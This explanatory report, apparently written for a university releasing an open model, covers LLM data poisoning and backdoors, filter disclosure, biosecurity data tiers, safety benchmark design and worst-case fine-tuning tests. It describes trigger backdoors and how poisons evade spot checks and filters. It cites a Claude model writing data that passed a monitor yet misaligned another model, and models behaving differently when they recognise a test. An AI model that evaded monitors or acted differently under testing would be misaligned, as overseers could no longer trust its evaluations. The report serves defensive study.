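Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

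Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the assumption was wrong for at least one simple backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In those models the poison made up only

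$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680 \text{ tokens}}{260 \text{ billion tokens}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training data.

The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining, though it is a nuisance rather than a danger. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that the model would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

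Researchers know less about how long a backdoor from pretraining would last. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one kind. They did not test whether any would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, and earlier studies are inconclusive. So nobody has shown that 250 web pages can put a dangerous backdoor into a finished assistant. But getting 250 pages into a web corpus is not hard, and they cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

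Spot checks are nearly useless against so few documents. Suppose that 250 of the 400 million documents in a corpus are poisoned and that a reviewer reads $n$ of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{400{,}000{,}000}\right)^{n}.$$

A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents has about a 0.6% chance of coming across a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 4.8 million, and might still not recognise the poisoned one. Automated screening can cover every document, but its developers need to know what to look for. A filter for weapons knowledge won't help, since a planted document can be about anything.

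*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make a poison stronger. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on an 8-billion-parameter model. When the team mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing a trigger name and to none of the others. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the team mixed in clean examples, while the rate without the trigger stayed at about 4%.

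The researchers suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example contains the trigger, little in the data links the strange behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task. Similar examples with neither the trigger nor the behaviour make that link clear. Clean data on unrelated subjects had less effect or none. The researchers tested only small models and did not test pretraining, so nobody knows how common the effect is in large training runs.

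A dataset from someone else may appear harmless when a developer fine-tunes a model on it alone, but still introduce a backdoor when combined with the developer's other training data. The developer should therefore test all of the donated data together with the rest of its corpus. If 250 documents were poisoned, a random 1% sample of the combined data would contain only two or three of them, far too few to have an effect. Even a well-designed test will miss a backdoor if the testers never try its trigger.

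Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify one source, such as an unusual template, before mixing data from several sources, so that these features can't act as triggers. They have not tested this precaution. Other people will combine a published dataset with data that its publisher has never seen, so the publisher can report that its own mixture passed certain tests but can't promise that every mixture will.

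Screening for bad behaviour can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that a Claude model, given a monitor to practise against, wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

Digital signatures guard against a simpler kind of tampering. The developer computes a hash for every file in a release and signs the list of hashes with a secret key, so anyone can verify that a copy matches what the developer published. A signature can't show that the files were clean to begin with, so it is most useful when combined with the source log. If someone later discovers poisoned documents from one website, the developer can look up which versions included documents from that site and tell people which models to retest.

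### Access matched to danger

The abuse images in LAION-5B had no legitimate use in training, so no one should have had access to them. Hazardous biological data is different because scientists need it to develop vaccines. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose grading such data by how much it would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use to decide how carefully to handle an organism. Most biological data would stay open, and restrictions would increase with the level. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made the case in the journal *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

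In a discussion with Lawfare, the authors said they want to classify data by the capability it supports rather than the pathogen it describes, which is difficult because someone must predict what future models will learn from each kind of data. A list of pathogens is easier to apply, but it would treat all data on one virus alike, even though some of it may teach a model very little.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology, in a statement linked to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. They supported the general idea, not this particular scheme.

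*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that developers check the origin and integrity of their training data, classify it by risk and exclude items such as restricted pathogen sequences. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for refusals in biology, recommends removing one class of content from pretraining data and opening another to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a framework from the nonprofit NTI that restricts AI tools instead of data.

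*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a writer at the University of Virginia, praises the data levels but raises the most concrete objection to them by considering how they would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists in China published the virus's genome openly in January 2020, and laboratories elsewhere soon used it to design tests and vaccines. If researchers had needed approval first, some of that work would have started later. An exception for emergencies would help, but officials would have to grant it early in an outbreak, when they know least about the danger.

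Restrictions also make research harder to reproduce, and they favour people at well-known institutions. A system that checks affiliation will serve a professor at a large university better than an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country. The NTI framework tries to balance security against fair access. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, makes a case for managed access that should appeal more to supporters of open science. He argues that much American biological data already sits in separate, incompatible collections, which holds back both innovation and security. A common system of managed access could lead owners to share data they now keep private.

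Controls are most likely to work on data that nobody has copied yet, and Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke include rules for newly created data. The objections are strongest for the lower grades, where a restriction would inconvenience many scientists and stop few attackers. The objections are weaker for a small top grade of new data that only a few laboratories need.

A single university can't build such a system. According to *BioTIER*, other fields already have ways to verify users by institution, but nobody has systematically applied them to AI and biosecurity. The university would do better to deposit any restricted data with an archive that already checks its users, such as one for medical records.

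### What to publish about a filter

A developer that filters hazardous documents out of its corpus has to decide how much of this process to disclose. If it publishes the filter and all the removed documents, outsiders can look for mistakes, but they also get a collection of hazardous documents they could use for fine-tuning.

A more precise filter makes the set of removed documents more useful to an attacker, because a larger share of them is hazardous. In the earlier illustration with invented error rates, a keyword list alone removed 33.7 million documents, of which about 1 in 86 was hazardous. Adding a classifier reduced the removed set to about 705,000 documents, of which more than half were hazardous.

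| What the developer releases | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| All removed documents | Every decision | A collection ready for fine-tuning |
| A hash of each removed document | Every decision, if they have the original corpus | The same collection, if the original corpus is public |
| Code and the trained classifier | How the filter treats any text | A tool for finding hazardous documents |
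| Code, amounts removed and error rates | The method, but not individual decisions | Little |
| Samples, to vetted reviewers only | The reviewers' findings | Little, unless a reviewer leaks them |
| A similar filter for proxy documents | Whether the method works on a related subject | Some related knowledge |

Publishing hashes of the dangerous documents removed from a text corpus can help people find those documents. Most text corpora come from public archives such as Common Crawl, so anyone can hash each document in the archive and see which ones are on the list. Hashes worked for abuse images because LAION's partners kept the lists private. Publishing the filtered corpus and naming the exact archive it came from reveals nearly as much, since people can compare the two. LAION's solution of hiding dangerous items among a much larger number of harmless ones works best with a crude filter,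 which also removes many harmless documents.

A developer can safely publish a single hash of the whole collection of removed documents. The hash reveals nothing about the individual documents, but a reviewer who later receives the collection can use it to confirm that the developer hasn't altered the collection since publishing the hash.

Publishing the trained classifier is risky for a similar reason, because anyone can run it on a public archive with little compute and keep the text it flags. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code and method but not the trained classifier, so that other laboratories can train their own to study the approach. A skilled attacker could do that too, but would first need labelled examples of hazardous text.

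Filters that catch planted data need more secrecy than filters that remove hazardous knowledge. A poisoner who has the exact filter can revise a document until it passes. Someone who wants hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model does not need to trick the filter, because they can fine-tune a copy after release.

Vetted reviewers can measure a filter's recall without publishing anything dangerous. They could bring their own hazardous papers, which the developer has never seen, and count how many the filter catches. If the true recall is 93% and the reviewers use 300 papers, the margin of error is about

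$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{300}} \approx 0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good filter from a poor one, though it may overstate how well the filter finds hazardous passages in messy web pages. The reviewers should test harmless biology papers as well, to measure how much useful text the filter removes. *BioTIER* makes a comparable exception for researchers who verify pretraining filters, even for content that it wants models to refuse to everyone else. The arrangement asks the public to trust the reviewers, so they should be independent of the developer and free to publish a bad result.

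Proxies allow the most open debate. A developer could filter out a harmless subject in place of the dangerous one, publish everything about the experiment and let others try to improve the method. But success with a proxy doesn't prove that the real filter works, and a proxy close to the real subject isn't completely harmless.

A developer can safely publish how much data it removed, what the filtering cost and how accurate the filter was, even if it withholds other details. Casper and colleagues note that without such figures, it is hard to work out why filtering succeeded in some experiments but seemed ineffective in gpt-oss. Several open dataset projects have gone further and released the software they used to collect and clean their data.

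A developer can withhold the removed documents and still call the model "open source", because the model never trained on them. It is less clear whether a trained classifier counts as part of the filtering code that the Open Source Initiative requires, so the university should ask before it claims the label.

### A checklist for the university

1. **Source log.** Record the origin, collection date and licence of every document, and who granted the licence. Label synthetic text with the model that wrote it.
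2. **Signed versions.** Compute a hash for each document on collection, sign every release, and list the sources that changed since the last one.
3. **Content scans.** Check any images against the hash lists of child-protection organisations before downloading or publishing them. Run the hazard and personal-data filters on all text, and test each donated dataset in combination with the main corpus.
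4. **Removal requests.** Publish a contact address, and remove a document when a complaint is plausible and the loss is small. Let owners of old copies find deletions by comparing versions, and group the sensitive ones with many harmless deletions.
5. **Access tiers.** Publish the openly licensed text, and describe or link to text that the university may not redistribute. Keep the virology adapter's training data and any hidden test items on a restricted server. Show removed hazardous documents only to vetted reviewers, and report illegal images to the authorities without sharing them with anyone else.

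## Building an open safety benchmark

Every requirement on the university's list includes a test with a pass mark. For biology, the university can use existing tests such as WMDP. It is unlikely to find a test of whether a chatbot will write scam letters in a language with four million speakers, so it will have to build one. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule for comparing the safety of models. If the university publishes its benchmark, other developers can run it, and outsiders can check the university's claims about its model.

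AILuminate, from the nonprofit MLCommons, is one of the best-documented examples. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, in which a tester sends a chatbot thousands of separate prompts, each designed to draw out a harmful answer, and a grading program counts how many answers break a written set of rules. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the organisation has run its AILuminate tests on 109 models.

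### Naming the harm and the user

AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Five are non-physical: fraud and other non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, so a tester can leave them out where they don't matter.

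For each category, a written standard separates acceptable answers from violations. A chatbot may explain how a type of fraud works but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. It may usually repeat general facts that a search engine would return, but it may not assemble public facts into a plan for a crime. This distinction is close to the idea of marginal risk, applied to a single answer.

These rules determine what a good score means. Medical advice with a disclaimer passes even if the advice is wrong. A chatbot can therefore recommend a dangerous dose, add "consult a doctor" and pass. The university can't use this category to show that its model gives safe medical advice, so it will need doctors to mark the answers.

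Ghosh and colleagues also specify a naive user, who asks for something harmful directly, and a knowledgeable user, who adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They say that an expert who studies the model's replies and adapts would get many more harmful answers, but neither user is such an expert. Both are ordinary users in the earlier list of actors, so the results provide little evidence about people with more skill.

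### Writing the items

MLCommons heard from more than 25 possible suppliers, invited six to submit proposals and hired three. The three suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts, which had to be new because old ones may already be in a model's training data. MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts and 1,000 per hazard. Fifteen volunteers then read 30 to 50 prompts each to check that they were realistic.

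The suppliers could produce French, Hindi and Chinese versions by machine translation with human revision. Many multilingual safety tests consist largely of translated English prompts, which can miss local harms. MLCommons therefore also commissioned an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to produce 1,000 prompts for each category. The university could do the same with bank fraud investigators, who know which tax office or parcel service local scammers often impersonate.

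The university should also include harmless requests. AILuminate contains only prompts that seek a bad answer, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning a model to refuse whole topics and may exclude those who do, but testing with harmless requests can detect the problem directly. For every request for a scam letter, the university could add a similar honest one, such as a bank's request for a letter warning its customers about scams, and report both refusal rates.

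### Choosing a grader

Human readers usually grade answers most accurately, but they are slow and don't always agree. A single language model used as a grader might favour systems from its own developer. AILuminate uses several models, which grade each answer together. To train some of them, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers. Three people judged each sample, and the majority decided its label.

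Each grader assigns a probability to "safe" and to "unsafe", and MLCommons measures its doubt by the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c.$$

A grader's entropy is about 0.20 when it is 95% sure and 0.69 when it is split evenly. MLCommons uses entropy to adjust how readily each grader calls an answer unsafe. It chose settings that miss few violations, so the graders wrongly flag many acceptable answers.

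As with filters for rare documents, the false flags can easily outnumber the real failures. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 1%, and that the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. The reported rate is then

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0288,$$

or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure. More than two-thirds of the flagged answers are in fact acceptable.

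A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them. If $r$ is the reported rate, $s$ the share of failures that the grader catches and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

With the numbers above, this gives back 1%, but the correction is very sensitive to $f$. If the tester knows only that $f$ lies between 1.5% and 2.5%, the corrected rate could be from 0.4% to 1.6%.

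A small developer can do better by having people read every flagged answer. In a test of 1,000 items, the grader in this example would flag about 29, and two native speakers could read them and remove the false flags in an afternoon. The grader would still miss a tenth of the real failures, so the readers should also check a random sample of the answers it passed.

MLCommons does not reveal which models are in its jury or how it combines their votes. A developer that had the exact grader could use it to filter a chatbot's answers, blocking every one that would count as a failure. The chatbot would get a perfect score, but harmful answers that the grader misses would still reach users. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out where the grader goes wrong.

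### Setting a baseline

Few people know whether a 3% failure rate is good, so AILuminate compares each system with a reference. The reference comes from the two safest "accessible" models, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the worse score of the two. If $S$ is the percentage of a system's answers that the grader flags, the grade depends on the ratio

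$$S^{*} = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers flagged, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

This baseline suits public-interest developers because it compares their models with small models that anyone can download, and the standard rises as those models improve. But a relative grade can also make a high failure rate sound acceptable. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test that adds adversarial prompts, a system earns "Good" with 7.7% to 23.1% of its answers flagged. A buyer who sees only the grade may not realize that the system could give harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts.

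Grading a system against a reference only partly corrects for grader error. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the error affects grades much less than raw scores because the reference has the same bias, but it can still change a grade. With the error rates from the earlier example, a reference that truly fails 1% of the time is measured at 2.88%, and a system that truly fails 2% of the time is measured at 3.76%. The measured ratio is 1.3 instead of 2, so the system is graded "Good" when it should be graded "Fair". False flags push every ratio towards 1, which makes models look more alike than they are.

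Grader errors also put the top grade out of reach. If the grader wrongly flags even 0.2% of good answers, a flawless model will typically exceed the 0.1% limit for that grade. No system has earned "Excellent" so far, and readers can't tell from the published grades how much of that is due to the models and how much to the grader.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Even a perfect grader sees only a sample of the things people might ask. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 items. For rare failures, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple margin of error:

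$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate, $n$ is the number of items and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so another model that fails 15 items out of the same number may be no worse.

The university's fraud requirement allows the model to help with at most 5% of 500 requests, which is 25 failures. But if a model fails exactly 25, the interval for its true failure rate runs from 3.4% to 7.3%, so the true rate could be well over the limit. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 5%, the university should accept no more than 15 failures. It could instead keep the pass mark at 25 and state that 5% is an estimate.

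These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the university writes 100 scam requests and makes ten slightly different versions of each, it has 1,000 items but much less evidence than 1,000 separate ideas would give. With $m$ versions of each request and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 items are worth about 182.

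Small categories have the widest intervals. AILuminate's limit for "Excellent" allows 12 failures among 12,000 prompts but only one among the 1,000 for a single hazard. A model with that one failure could have a true failure rate anywhere from 0.02% to 0.56%. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's error band can span more than one grade. Most benchmark developers are less careful. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

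### How open models scored

The named results for open-weight models are old. The English grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are for models from 2024.

| Model | English grade | With output moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | Very Good | |
| Phi 3.5 MoE (Microsoft) | Very Good | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Good | |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Good | |
| Phi 3.5 Mini (Microsoft) | Good | |
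| Mistral Large (Mistral) | Fair | Good |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | Fair | Good |
| OLMo 7B (Ai2) | Poor | |

Size made little difference, since Google's 9-billion-parameter model got a better grade than Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Both Mistral models rose a grade when MLCommons added a filter on their output. The filter is separate from the model, so the lower grade is the better guide for judging a downloadable model. Ghosh and colleagues included OLMo as a control because it was older and had less safety training. The later OLMo 2 models did fairly well on HarmBench.

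MLCommons gave Gemma 2 9B only a "Good" grade in French. The model may be less safe in French, or the reference or the grader's mistakes may differ between the languages. We can't tell which from the grade alone. A Chinese version is still a demonstration, with 15 unnamed systems, and MLCommons lists a Hindi version as in development.

In the draft jailbreak test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade on adversarial prompts than on ordinary harmful requests, and six of them fell by two grades. A hospital can't use these results to choose a model because the systems aren't named, but the results suggest that developers should report ordinary and adversarial results separately.

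### Publishing the items or hiding them

A published test lets anyone look for bad items, rerun the scoring and add new models, but it also lets developers train on the items. Such training is one form of contamination, in which test material reaches a model's training data and makes the score meaningless as a measure of anything but familiarity with the test. A model may also find the answers during the test. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* describes a coding benchmark built from real software bugs that people had already fixed, where models searched the project's records for the fix.

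HarmBench, released in 2024, has fully public items and a public grader, so the Apertus team could test its own models and many others in the same way. HarmBench is also part of HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that most models from 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, so the differences between their scores may be too small to be meaningful.

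The average hides large differences in HarmBench scores. The figures below are from the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), and higher scores are better.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
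| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Every model in this group scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests, so those tests raise every average. In November 2025, HarmBench could still separate these models, although the best one scored close to the maximum. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether a score of 0.98 reflects general caution or practice on public test items.

A list of harmful requests would give a criminal little help because it leaves out the answers. A test of hazardous knowledge also needs an answer key, which could help a criminal, so WMDP uses proxies for that knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to laboratory practice because it measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that this skill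 depends on practical knowledge scientists pick up more from colleagues than from textbooks. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and its makers share the questions only with selected developers and researchers.

*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that when the test came out in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released in April 2025. Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes results on the text-only part, which has 107 of the current 279 questions.

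Comparing frontier models with experts is no longer very informative, because the best models outscored experts long ago. The test is more useful for the university, whose small model should score far below those models. The university could check that its model scores no higher than similar published models. Readers would have to trust the test's makers that experts score only 22% because the questions are hard, not because some answers in the key are wrong.

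AILuminate has a practice set of prompts and a secret official set. In 2025, MLCommons put a tenth of the practice prompts online and gave out the rest on request; it now describes all 12,000 as public. Because both sets come from the same pool, a model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it. A small gap is weaker evidence that a model hasn't, since the same suppliers wrote both sets and a model could learn their style from the practice prompts and improve on both.

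| Remedy | What it protects against | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden items | Training on the test | A public sample | The keeper may make mistakes or have favourites |
| Rotation | Lasting damage from a leak | Retired items | New items may be harder or easier than old ones |
| Harmless proxies | Spreading dangerous detail | Everything | Developers can train on them, and they may predict the real danger poorly |
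| Vetted access | Both, in part | Reviewers can check everything | A reviewer may leak items, and someone must choose the reviewers |

Hidden test items work better for open-weight models than for hosted ones. To test a hosted chatbot, the benchmark's maintainers have to send the secret prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. The maintainers can run an open-weight model on their own machines without revealing the prompts.

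Fully open developers have another advantage, because anyone can search their published training data for test items. The university can make this easier by putting a unique random string, called a canary, in every test file. Developers can use the canary to filter these files out of their training data, and a model that can complete the string was probably trained on them. MLCommons considered a canary for version 1.0 but did not adopt one.

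For its fraud test, the university could write 1,500 requests and assign them at random to public, hidden and reserve sets of 500 each. It could publish a hash of the hidden set on the first day, then publish the set itself when it replaces it with the reserve set, so that anyone could check that the hidden set had not changed. Publishing hidden items later is safe for fraud requests, but the university should never publish hidden questions that have hazardous answers.

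### When a safety score measures ability

A benchmark with good items and an accurate grader can still measure general ability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested for this by combining each model's results on standard ability tests into one score, then calculating how closely that score correlated, across models, with results on each safety benchmark. For many benchmarks the correlation was high. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing and recommends that safety research concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with ability.

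A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. People who ask a chatbot about medicine benefit from true answers even if the model gives them only because it is more capable. The companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on safety training, which would make safety and capability scores rise together without one causing the other. The correlation is a better reason to object to misleading advertising than to stop measuring these properties.

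Some safety scores do not rise with a model's ability. Stanford HAI describes a comparison of 11 models in which GPT-4 was the most accurate, but the much weaker Llama 2 7B was the best at avoiding toxic answers. HarmBench scores also vary widely among strong models, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

Weak models can have the opposite problem and look safer than they are. In an early trial with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood a dangerous request. Further training could unintentionally remove that kind of safety. The university should check whether its model can write a convincing letter from a parcel service when the purpose is honest. If it can't, a low score for scam letters is no evidence that it would decline to write them. Plotting safety scores against ability would also let readers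 compare the model with others of similar strength.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) called such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice and made tests that still work on these models a research priority.

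AILuminate's prompts may be fairly easy to recognise as test items. They are single messages that specialists wrote to be clear and easy to grade, while real people ramble, make spelling mistakes and reach the harmful part after a long conversation. The university could write each fraud request in two forms, one like a test item and one like a genuine message, and compare the failure rates. A large gap would be a warning sign that the model behaves differently when it is being tested, though the difference in wording could also cause it.

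This problem is probably less serious for a small model, which may not be able to tell the difference reliably, but it still affects how long a benchmark stays useful. Once a test becomes well known, people discuss it online and those discussions end up in later training data, so models can learn what the test looks like even if they never see the hidden items.

### Keeping the test current

MLCommons requires anyone who cites a result from an outdated version of its benchmark to label the result obsolete. It also holds reserve prompts to move into the official set if models appear to have trained on the current ones. When the university changes its items, it should run several older models on both versions. If all of them fail more often on the new items, the new version is harder, and a new model's higher failure rate may not mean it is less safe.

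Adversarial prompts go out of date fastest. The French company PRISM Eval, which worked with MLCommons, automatically revised its prompts in response to a model's answers. Within five rounds, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78%, and methods that worked on one model often failed on another. A fixed list of jailbreaks therefore mainly tests how a model handles old attacks. For adversarial testing, the university could hire people who adapt their attacks to each model and report how much effort they needed.

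### Who pays and who decides

MLCommons has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for trade associations. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. Anyone can join the working group behind AILuminate, and its participants come from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as universities and nonprofits. The group benefits from their expertise, but some of them work for companies whose models it grades. Sponsors of the first version could choose to have their systems included in the results.

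Developers can also keep their models out of the results. MLCommons names three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met its criteria but were left out because their developers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit them. The AILuminate paper's lead author works at NVIDIA. Publishing the names of omitted models is good practice, but buyers still have no grade for them.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to offer developers private practice tests, official tests and a risk label that non-specialists can understand. Income from the programme could pay for new test items, which are expensive. But it would also give MLCommons a reason to please its customers, and repeated practice tests could teach developers to pass the official one. MLCommons could reduce this second risk by limiting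 the number of attempts and publishing how many each developer made.

Some public bodies already take part. The AI Verify Foundation, which helped to develop AILuminate, belongs to a Singaporean government agency. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST began to offer voluntary tests on hidden data in an isolated environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks are in image analysis, but the same arrangement could also work for testing chatbot safety. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that government AI institutes have also agreed on principles for reproducible and transparent evaluations.

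A public body could pay for tests in languages that bring companies little revenue. It could also hold the hidden test items for several laboratories, so that none of them grades its own model, and test every widely downloaded model where the licence allows, whether or not the developer agrees. But a government in control of the benchmark could define "hate" or acceptable election advice to suit itself. A public comment period on the rules, which AILuminate's first version lacked, would help. The university could publish its draft definition of fraud, invite banks, victims' groups and other laboratories to criticise it, and give the hidden items to the national standards agency before testing its own model.

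## Testing the model as others could alter it

A benchmark score applies to the model that its developer publishes, but people will also run copies that others have retrained, combined with another model or stripped of refusals. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, nobody has to test these copies before using them, and each round of changes can take them further from the version that passed testing. According to the paper, removing a model's safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

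Casper and colleagues report that people have already released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, included such models in a pilot test and found that they had almost no guardrails left.

Removing a model's refusals can greatly change its score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Human experts scored roughly 20%. After OpenAI retrained a copy as an attacker might, the copy outscored the experts.

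The university should therefore assess the most dangerous version that somebody could make from its model. Let $D(v)$ be the score of version $v$ on a test of dangerous ability, and let $V_B(M)$ be all the versions that someone with budget $B$ could make from model $M$, including $M$ itself. If $E$ is the set of models that people can already download, the release adds

$$\Delta_B = \max_{v \in V_B(M)} D(v) - \max_{m \in E}\,\max_{v \in V_B(m)} D(v).$$

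Testers can try only some of the possible altered versions, so they will usually underestimate how dangerous both the new model and the existing ones could become. The release will look more dangerous than it is if they work harder at altering the new model than the existing ones, and safer than it is if they make only a weak attempt to alter the new model.

### Running the test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss.

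The developer starts by choosing the attacker's budget, because someone with unlimited money could train a new model instead. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled team with good training software and at least $1 million to spend on chips, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget would be too high for the university. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in the alignment pretraining experiment took about 20,000 chip-hours each, or $80,000 at $4 per chip-hour, so an attacker with $1 million could train a dozen unfiltered models of that size and would not need the university's. For a small developer, a sensible upper limit on the attacker's budget is the cost of training a comparable model without the safeguards.

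The developer then makes a version without refusals. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and checked that it still did well on general science questions. This check matters because crude retraining can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help much. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a shared toolkit for testing altered models, counts only alterations that lower the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%.

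Testing a version without refusals shows what the model can already do. A determined attacker would also train the model in the dangerous subject, so OpenAI made further versions for biology and for hacking. It trained the biology version to use web search and on biology datasets, some of which took expert knowledge to build. It trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

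Next, the developer measures the altered versions' dangerous abilities and compares them with those of models people can already use. OpenAI compared its altered versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat.

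The last step is to report the difference and its uncertainty. The university's biology requirement says that an altered copy must do no better than similar published models. Suppose the altered copy answers a share $\hat{p}_1 = 0.48$ of the questions correctly and the best altered rival $\hat{p}_2 = 0.47$. With $n$ questions, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$(\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1) + \hat{p}_2(1-\hat{p}_2)}{n}}.$$

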